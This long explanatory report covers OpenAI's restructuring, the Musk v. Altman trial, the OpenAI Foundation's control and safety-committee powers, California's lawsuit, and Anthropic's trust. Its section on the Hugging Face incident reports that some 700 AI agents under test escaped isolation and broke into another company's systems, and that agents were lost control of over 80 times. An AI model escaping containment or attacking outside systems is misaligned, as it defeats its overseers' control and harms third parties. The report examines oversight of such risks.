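OpenAI had considered removing the nonprofit from control well before this crisis. In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to take the nonprofit out of "formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". A tax-exempt charity must not operate for private interests, and one that controls a company enriching its investors and staff may have to show that it doesn't. The change would reduce the risk to the nonprofit's tax exemption, but it would also end the nonprofit's control of the company.

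Investors also wanted OpenAI to change its structure. OpenAI's lawyers later told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their funding conditional on a new structure.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public-benefit corporation (PBC). The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in fields such as health and education. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* noted that OpenAI did not announce that control would move to the for-profit company. Critics assumed it would. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided that month to keep the nonprofit in control, which suggests the question had been open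 until then.

A California deputy attorney general had already written to OpenAI on 6 December, stating that its founding documents irrevocably dedicated its assets to charity. The deputy asked what those assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them.

Opponents of the plan wanted different things. Meta, a competitor, wrote to the attorney general on 12 December that approval would let start-ups enjoy the tax advantages of a nonprofit until they were ready to make money. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware since Altman's return. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, thought the nonprofit had stopped exerting any real authority over the business. He wanted OpenAI to give up its nonprofit status and, in return, pay an entirely separate charity.

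One precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Weissman estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected the offer, and its lawyers called it a sham, citing reports that Musk would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned its plan. Even if the offer was insincere, it made it harder to argue that control of OpenAI was worth little.

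In *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing its say over how OpenAI built AGI.

The disagreement is about what the nonprofit was for. If a nonprofit created to protect a forest it owns sells the forest to a logging company at a fair price and gives the money to hospitals, it does some good but abandons its purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the letter's signatories thought controlling a leading developer of AGI was its best way to do that. Weissman's approach makes more sense if the nonprofit had already lost control in practice. Legal control would then be a power it couldn't use, whereas an independent charity with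 $30 billion could at least spend the money.

### OpenAI reverses course

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later its lawyers replied, in a letter to California's attorney general, to a petition from the group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They wrote that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove any of them at any time for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission or sell itself.

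The petitioners believed that OpenAI had already failed to protect charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the company, and that nobody had diverted them. The nonprofit, they said, had received fair value for the staff and technology it gave up in 2019. They pointed out that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also has a nonprofit parent and a for-profit subsidiary. They also quoted former employees supporting Musk in court, who had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard" when arguing against dismantling it.

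This defence depends heavily on the 2019 valuation. A price that was fair for a research laboratory with no commercial product would look tiny after ChatGPT's success, but that doesn't prove the valuer made a mistake, since nobody in 2019 knew that success was coming. The residual was the nonprofit's main protection against having sold too early, because it would pay out if the company became worth far more than anyone expected. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would exchange that right for ordinary shares, which would give it money sooner but a smaller part of the largest possible gains.

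OpenAI's lawyers also complained that the petitioners wanted to block a restructuring "that is not being contemplated". That was true by mid-May, but the petition was dated 9 April, almost four weeks before OpenAI changed its plan.

OpenAI said it made the decision after consulting civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Pressure from the two states probably mattered most, because the attorneys general could take OpenAI to court, while Public Citizen and the signatories of the open letter could only ask for action. Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure, since a judge had offered an early trial two months before.

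OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, on conditions it had agreed with the two states. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept legal control of the new company, OpenAI Group, but owned only about 26% of its shares.

### Musk v. Altman: the promises

Musk had sued in August 2024. His main claim was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Such a trust exists when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source.

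No written contract contained those conditions. At a hearing in early 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without one, and his lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 the judge declined to block the restructuring before a trial. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but thought the existence of a charitable trust "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

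Musk also had to show standing. California's attorney general had refused an application to make him a relator, a private person who sues with the state's authority, so he could sue only as a donor. OpenAI argued that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust. It added that Musk had given the money through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. These funds take legal ownership of a gift and then pass it to a charity the donor recommends.

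Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She held that California law lets donors sue over a trust they created, and that people who give through an intermediary keep that right. Taking it away, she reasoned, would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Her ruling helps only donors who gave for a specific purpose, and other courts don't have to follow it. But charity oversight is weak because it depends on state attorneys general, and the ruling offers one way to reduce that dependence.

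She also decided that a jury should hear the evidence about the promises. In September 2017 Musk had emailed the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance.

Brockman's private notes from that November are more awkward for OpenAI. After the founders assured Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", apparently meaning a for-profit company with a public benefit. Brockman also wrote about telling Musk they were committed: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Another entry reads "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

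The notes are good evidence that Brockman doubted the assurances when he gave them, but weaker evidence that Musk's gifts had carried conditions, because Musk had made most of the gifts by then. OpenAI could also point out that Musk had wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and Gonzalez Rogers saw evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the donations carried no conditions.

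### The trial and the verdict

Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial began in late April 2026. Two of the original 26 claims remained, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026): breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept a benefit that in fairness they should give back. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties.

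Musk asked the court to award as much as $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, and make OpenAI a nonprofit research organisation again.

Before jurors could consider any of this, they had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, counted from when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. Since he sued in August 2024, the trust claim was too late if he had enough information before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he had it before August 2022.

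OpenAI had considerable evidence that Musk knew early about its for-profit arm. Altman sent Musk a draft of the terms for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, but later that March he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

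Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it had changed. Altman had told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either the size of the profit cap or that the nonprofit had transferred substantially all its assets. Musk claimed that he understood the full extent of the changes only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

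On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), she adopted the finding as her own and dismissed the claims. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune (2026)).

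Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, or whether the 2019 company or the 2025 restructuring was lawful. Gonzalez Rogers had kept the attorneys general's decisions on the restructuring from the jury, partly because nobody from either office would be there to answer questions about them. OpenAI's agreement with California states that it has "no impact on any other case".

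The time limit makes it hard for a donor to challenge a charity that changes by small steps. The donor may have little harm to show after the first step, but by the time the change is obvious, the time limit may have been running for years. Musk was unusually well informed, though, and had a public record of complaints. Someone who gave $1,000 and never saw a draft of the partnership's terms might find it easier to argue that they sued in time, but would still have to prove that the gift came with conditions.

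Musk complained on X that the judge and jury had ruled on "a calendar technicality", and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The American Bazaar). His lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult to win, because when Musk should have known is a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn such findings. The unusual use of an advisory jury could also complicate the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), said that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk would be challenging the judge's own decision.

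The verdict also left unresolved claims that the judge had set aside for a possible second phase. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking competition law, and OpenAI's counterclaims accuse Musk of unfair competition. If the appeal succeeded, a court might still have to decide what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 and whether they kept their word.

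## The OpenAI Foundation's powers and how they have been used

Musk's lawsuit left OpenAI's restructuring in place, so the company still operates under the conditions it accepted from California and Delaware in October 2025. These conditions appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and in a very similar statement of no objection that Delaware issued the next day. OpenAI made 20 commitments, and in return neither attorney general opposed the restructuring.

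Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company and get a fair deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. She also wanted its safety mission to come before the company's financial interests. The agreements serve these aims through different powers, some much stronger than others.

### What the Foundation owns

The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group's common stock in the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has called the extra shares "significant" but has not disclosed how many there are, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners behind the April 2025 open letter.

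The Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever OpenAI Group sells new shares to other investors. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated in a September review of OpenAI's compliance that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if the company issued new shares for all of that money. The smaller stake was worth more, about $190 billion, because the company's value had risen so much.

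This wealth gives the Foundation money for charity, but also a reason to want a high share price. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the Foundation towards speed when caution would serve the public better. But a six-month delay seems unlikely to decide whether the company grows tenfold in 15 years. The ordinary shares create a more immediate conflict. If a delay knocked 10% off the share price, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion on paper.

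### Control without ownership

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which are separate from common stock and held only by the Foundation. As long as it holds them, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation could own none of OpenAI Group's common stock and still choose its whole board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out to prospective investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, needs at least some of Meta's equity to control Meta. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

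Selling the common stock would still weaken the Foundation's control somewhat. Under OpenAI Group's charter, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation can vote its common shares against a removal. Assuming one vote per share, overcoming its opposition would have taken about 90% of the other stockholders' votes when the Foundation held 26% of the stock. It takes about 86% now that the Foundation holds 22.3%, and would take 67% if the Foundation sold all its common stock.

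Investors could remove three directors a year from a board of nine, including for being too cautious. Only the Foundation could choose the replacements, but its candidates would know that investors could remove directors again the following year.

Class N stock also protects the company's directors from investors, whatever the directors' priorities are. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's bid. If the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the business, the campaigners argue, Class N would mainly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. Founders' special shares do the same in many technology companies.

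### Decisions that need the Foundation's consent

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, rewrite its corporate governance guidelines, or sell itself or its material assets. It also needs approval to issue more Class N stock, create most kinds of new shares with the right to vote on directors, or change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

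These approval rights protect the structure but leave business decisions to the company, including those on budgets, the choice of chief executive, lobbying and government contracts. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could in principle have made any of these decisions. Now it has to influence them through the directors it appoints, unless they raise a question of safety or security.

The Foundation has also lost the power to govern AGI, which it never had occasion to use. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI once the company built it, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. OpenAI could therefore have kept AGI off the market if that was better for humanity. The restructuring ended both the promise and the exclusion.

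The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The agreement gives the attorney general no express veto, but the notice period allows enough time to ask a court to intervene.

Not For Private Gain found no sign that the company had taken any of the six steps without approval. This is weak evidence that the power works, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company ever asked for approval or the Foundation ever refused it.

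### The mission-only rule and the power to halt a release

The most unusual commitment is that, for "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's charter overrides the balancing duty that a PBC's directors normally have. On these issues, the directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests.

In the earlier example of a six-month delay that would cost $2 billion, OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore the loss to stockholders. They could still release the model immediately if they honestly believed this was better for humanity.

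The rule therefore limits the reasons directors may act on more than the decisions they may reach. Almost any profitable product can be presented as a benefit to humanity, and anyone accusing the directors of breaking the rule would have to prove what really motivated them. An email about quarterly revenue would be useful evidence, but minutes that mention only benefits to humanity would be hard to challenge.

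The rule's scope is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". The rule clearly covers a decision to hold back a dangerous model. It might also cover a decision to spend less on monitoring, but it probably wouldn't cover a campaign against a safety law.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in the words of the agreement with the California Attorney General's Office.

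The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but cannot sit on OpenAI Group's. Kolter may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive any safety information that its directors receive. But if employees notice a problem and nobody reports it to the company's board, the agreement doesn't guarantee that Kolter will hear of it.

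OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority. California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract and any material changes to it, and to receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The agreement does not require notice when the Foundation's board changes the committee's members.

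### Two boards, mostly the same people

The Foundation's power to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors means little if its own board members would have to dismiss themselves. When the restructuring took effect, all of them except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. In July 2026, the Foundation used its power of appointment to add David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Each joined both boards.

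California and Delaware had given the Foundation a year to find at least one more director who would not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, describes this as a last-minute appointment that did the bare minimum. The appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline, but the criticism that it did the bare minimum is fair, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

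These nine people owe a duty to the mission as Foundation directors, but as directors of OpenAI Group they must, on most subjects, balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The agreements require annual training on the difference. Suppose the nine approve a risky business plan as directors of OpenAI Group, and Kolter and Christiano want the Foundation to replace some of them because of it. If the nine still support the plan when they vote as Foundation directors, Kolter and Christiano will lose nine to two.

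Some overlap between the two boards helps the Foundation control the company, but nine out of 11 directors is more than it needs for that purpose. Directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than outsiders would, and a board made up entirely of outsiders might have less practical control, even with the same legal powers. Poor relations with the staff also contributed to the old nonprofit board's failure in 2023. However, Kolter already has the right to attend the company's meetings without being one of its directors.

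Some directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six such directors among the ten then on the Foundation's board, including Vélez and Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Sam Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. The agreements require most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but they let the Group's board decide which relationships would compromise a director's judgment. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board can meet the requirement if it counts only employment as compromising.

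The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned Cerebras shares. Those holdings are a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that OpenAI paid too much. It matters more whether directors without a stake in Cerebras approved the contract and whether its terms were fair.

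### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Musk's trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

This sworn testimony shows that the committee has some practical effect. Nobody has disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. Those details matter because a week's wait for a missing test result would be routine, but holding back a finished product for three months while a competitor launched its own would seriously test the structure. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

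Not For Private Gain also looked for people who help the committee. The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. The campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, although it had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive by September.

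At the trial, Taylor said that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have a diminished view of the Foundation's role. But Taylor had been asked only whether the nonprofit employed its own safety researchers. The remark therefore isn't strong evidence about the committee, though it confirms that the committee relies on research by the company it oversees.

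OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the people and technology that the Foundation reasonably requests for its mission, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats proper staffing of the committee as a requirement of the agreement, but under these terms the Foundation has to request the staff. If the committee has none, the company may have refused to provide them, or the Foundation may never have asked. The second explanation would be worse for the idea of nonprofit control, because the Foundation would have had the right to more help and not used it.

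Christiano's appointment added expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. Christiano thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable, but was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took it. Someone with these views is unlikely to approve releases automatically, though one member cannot do the work of a staff.

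### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until days later, after Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion.

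OpenAI's employees had missed chances to prevent it. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, they linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". A related failure followed on 4 July. The company fixed the immediate problem and resumed testing three days later.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Either employees told the committee in June and its failure to act was a serious lapse, or the committee was overseeing safety without knowing about the company's most important safety problem.

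The power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better safeguards for the tests. But a planned release gives the committee a set date and a finished model to review, while warning signs during testing can appear on any day, and part-time directors will see them only if somebody tells them.

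Not For Private Gain classes the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of the incident. The suspicion is reasonable, but a breach would be hard to prove. The rule binds directors, and employees made the known decisions in June and July. The employees may also have misjudged the danger without thinking about profit. The case would be much stronger if there were evidence that directors had approved weak safeguards to save time or money.

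OpenAI's response delayed its own work enough to suggest that it took the matter seriously. In August it said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It paused some work on its Astra models, which it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. OpenAI's management could have taken all these steps without the Foundation, and the public record doesn't show whether the committee required any of them.

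The company's main safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, still dated from April 2025 when Not For Private Gain reviewed it. It did not mention that OpenAI now consisted of a nonprofit and a PBC, or that the SSC could order the company to reduce a risk, which is the committee's most important power. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework.

That autumn, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed appealed directly to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. Two of the three had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted in good faith within the company's norms. This is only their side of a disputed dismissal, but the danger they describe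 is real because the committee has no known staff of its own and depends on employees who are willing to report bad news.

### California sues both halves of OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, and misleading the public about how closely it supervised them. It blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety.

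Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

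OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had also reported break-ins by their own models that summer. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident the most serious in scale and sophistication.

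Bonta brought the suit under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He is not seeking to enforce the restructuring agreements, and the state could bring the same claims against a company with no nonprofit parent. Bonta argues in the complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

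Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers, but having to change its practices and give up profits would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

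The state will probably find ordinary law easier to use here than the restructuring agreements. To show that OpenAI misled the public, Bonta can compare what the company said about its safeguards with what it did. A case under the agreements would need a broken commitment. OpenAI promised in them to maintain a committee with certain powers and a rule about what directors may consider, but not that its tests would be safe, so it could keep its commitments even if its safety work went badly wrong.

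The complaint names as defendants both OpenAI Group and the Foundation, which is supposed to supervise it on behalf of the public. It calls both "OpenAI" and accuses them of the same conduct. It also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former employees. The same words appear in the statement Christiano made two months earlier on joining the Foundation's board.

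### How far OpenAI has kept its promises

Bonta could still bring a separate case over the restructuring. Disputes under the agreement with the California Attorney General's Office go to the same San Francisco court, and the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. California's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information. The agreement sets no fines. It applies only to its two parties, so a member of the public who believes OpenAI has broken it has to persuade the attorney general to act.

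In one respect this is more supervision than OpenAI had before. The attorneys general could always investigate the old nonprofit, but had no schedule for doing so. Now members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. The meetings are private, so the officials may know much more than OpenAI's critics about how the structure is working.

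Not For Private Gain went through the 20 commitments one by one in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment.

| Verdict, September 2026 | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation holds the Class N stock; the SSC can delay releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Written approval for the six protected matters; meetings with the attorneys general |
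| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Too early to judge | 2 | A second director on the Foundation's board alone; an annual public report on the mission |

The campaigners found no clear breach, but they confirmed only five commitments as fully kept. The largest group consists of commitments they presumed OpenAI was keeping because they had no evidence that it wasn't. Two others were too early to judge, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them.

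The *OpenAI Report Card* is more critical, concluding that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" for control but not their intent. It also accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring and of dissolving four safety teams over about two years. But *Not For Private Gain* found no public change to the mission after the restructuring, and the agreements kept the mission already stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Both accounts can be right if the wording changed earlier. The team closures may be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the mission's wording, but the agreements do not require it to keep any particular team.

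Jennings presented the agreements in 2025 as guardrails that would give safety "primacy". In September 2026, Bonta said California had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Two months later the state was accusing OpenAI of putting growth first. No court has tested that accusation yet, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agreements had already made safety the priority in practice.

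### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an IPO (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December it planned to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors had shown less interest than it expected.

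Listing OpenAI Group's shares on a stock exchange would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation can appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock, whoever owns the other shares. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's written approval to give new investors shares with a vote in director elections, with a limited exception for some Class B stock. If the company wanted to cut the Class N rights to make its shares more attractive, the Foundation would have to consent and give California 21 days' notice. The nine directors who sit on both boards would have most of the votes on whether to consent.

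The SSC's approval right is less secure because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the contract will remain in force after the listing. If the Foundation and OpenAI Group amended it, they would have to send the new version promptly to California's attorney general, but the agreement does not expressly require them to wait for a response.

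New shares would also dilute the Foundation's common stock. The $20 billion fundraising would reduce a 22.3% stake only slightly, to about 21.9%, if the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. A large public offering would reduce it further, and the Foundation might sell shares to pay for its grants. Each reduction would make it easier for other stockholders to reach the two-thirds vote they need to remove a director.

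EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, wants regulators to act before the listing. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition has asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether OpenAI's governance protects against conflicts of interest. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, have also urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI explains these risks to investors. They write that no tax-exempt charity has ever taken public a company it controls.

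For investors, the risk is that the Foundation might use its powers. If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halted a major release a week after the listing, the share price could fall sharply. The new stockholders could sue, and the usual $2 million ownership threshold for a listed PBC would let many more of them do so. But OpenAI Group's charter forbids its directors to consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, so a suit based only on financial losses would probably fail. Stockholders who wanted a different board would have to remove directors a few at a time and let the Foundation choose the replacements.

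## A trust that elects directors: Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI, which put a charity above its company, Anthropic has no parent organisation. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) a single share that carries the right to elect directors but no right to profits. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, its founders received a special share with a majority of the votes on most other matters. How far the LTBT can control the board now depends largely on one of the board's seven seats.

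### Why PBC status was not enough

Anthropic explained in 2023 that PBC status lets directors weigh interests other than the stockholders' but leaves stockholders with the power to elect, remove and sue them. Stockholders may therefore refuse to re-elect a director because he or she lawfully voted to hold back a dangerous model. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, which gives them another reason to side with stockholders.

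Anthropic thought this mattered more for AI than for most products, because AI might affect outsiders more than any earlier technology. The effects could include threats to national security and great benefits to health. Customers and suppliers can negotiate over how a deal affects them, but the general public has no contract with the company and no bargaining power.

Anthropic argued that safety and commercial success rarely conflict in day-to-day decisions, and it expected the trust to leave those decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone. The trust was meant for extreme events. For example, it could make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if that meant a competitor got to market first.

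### A trust with no beneficiaries

In most trusts, trustees hold property for particular people. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandchildren and the trustees waste it, the grandchildren can sue. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so it has no beneficiary who can sue. Delaware's purpose trust statute therefore lets the trust's founding agreement name the people who can enforce it.

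The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the same purpose as Anthropic. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure the company balances stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The trust has seats for five trustees. A Delaware trust institution handles a few administrative tasks, which keeps the trust under Delaware law.

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the LTBT has no financial interest in its company's success, but it also has no fortune with which to hire its own experts. Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the trust, describe an agreement under which the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board decides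 which requests for resources are reasonable.

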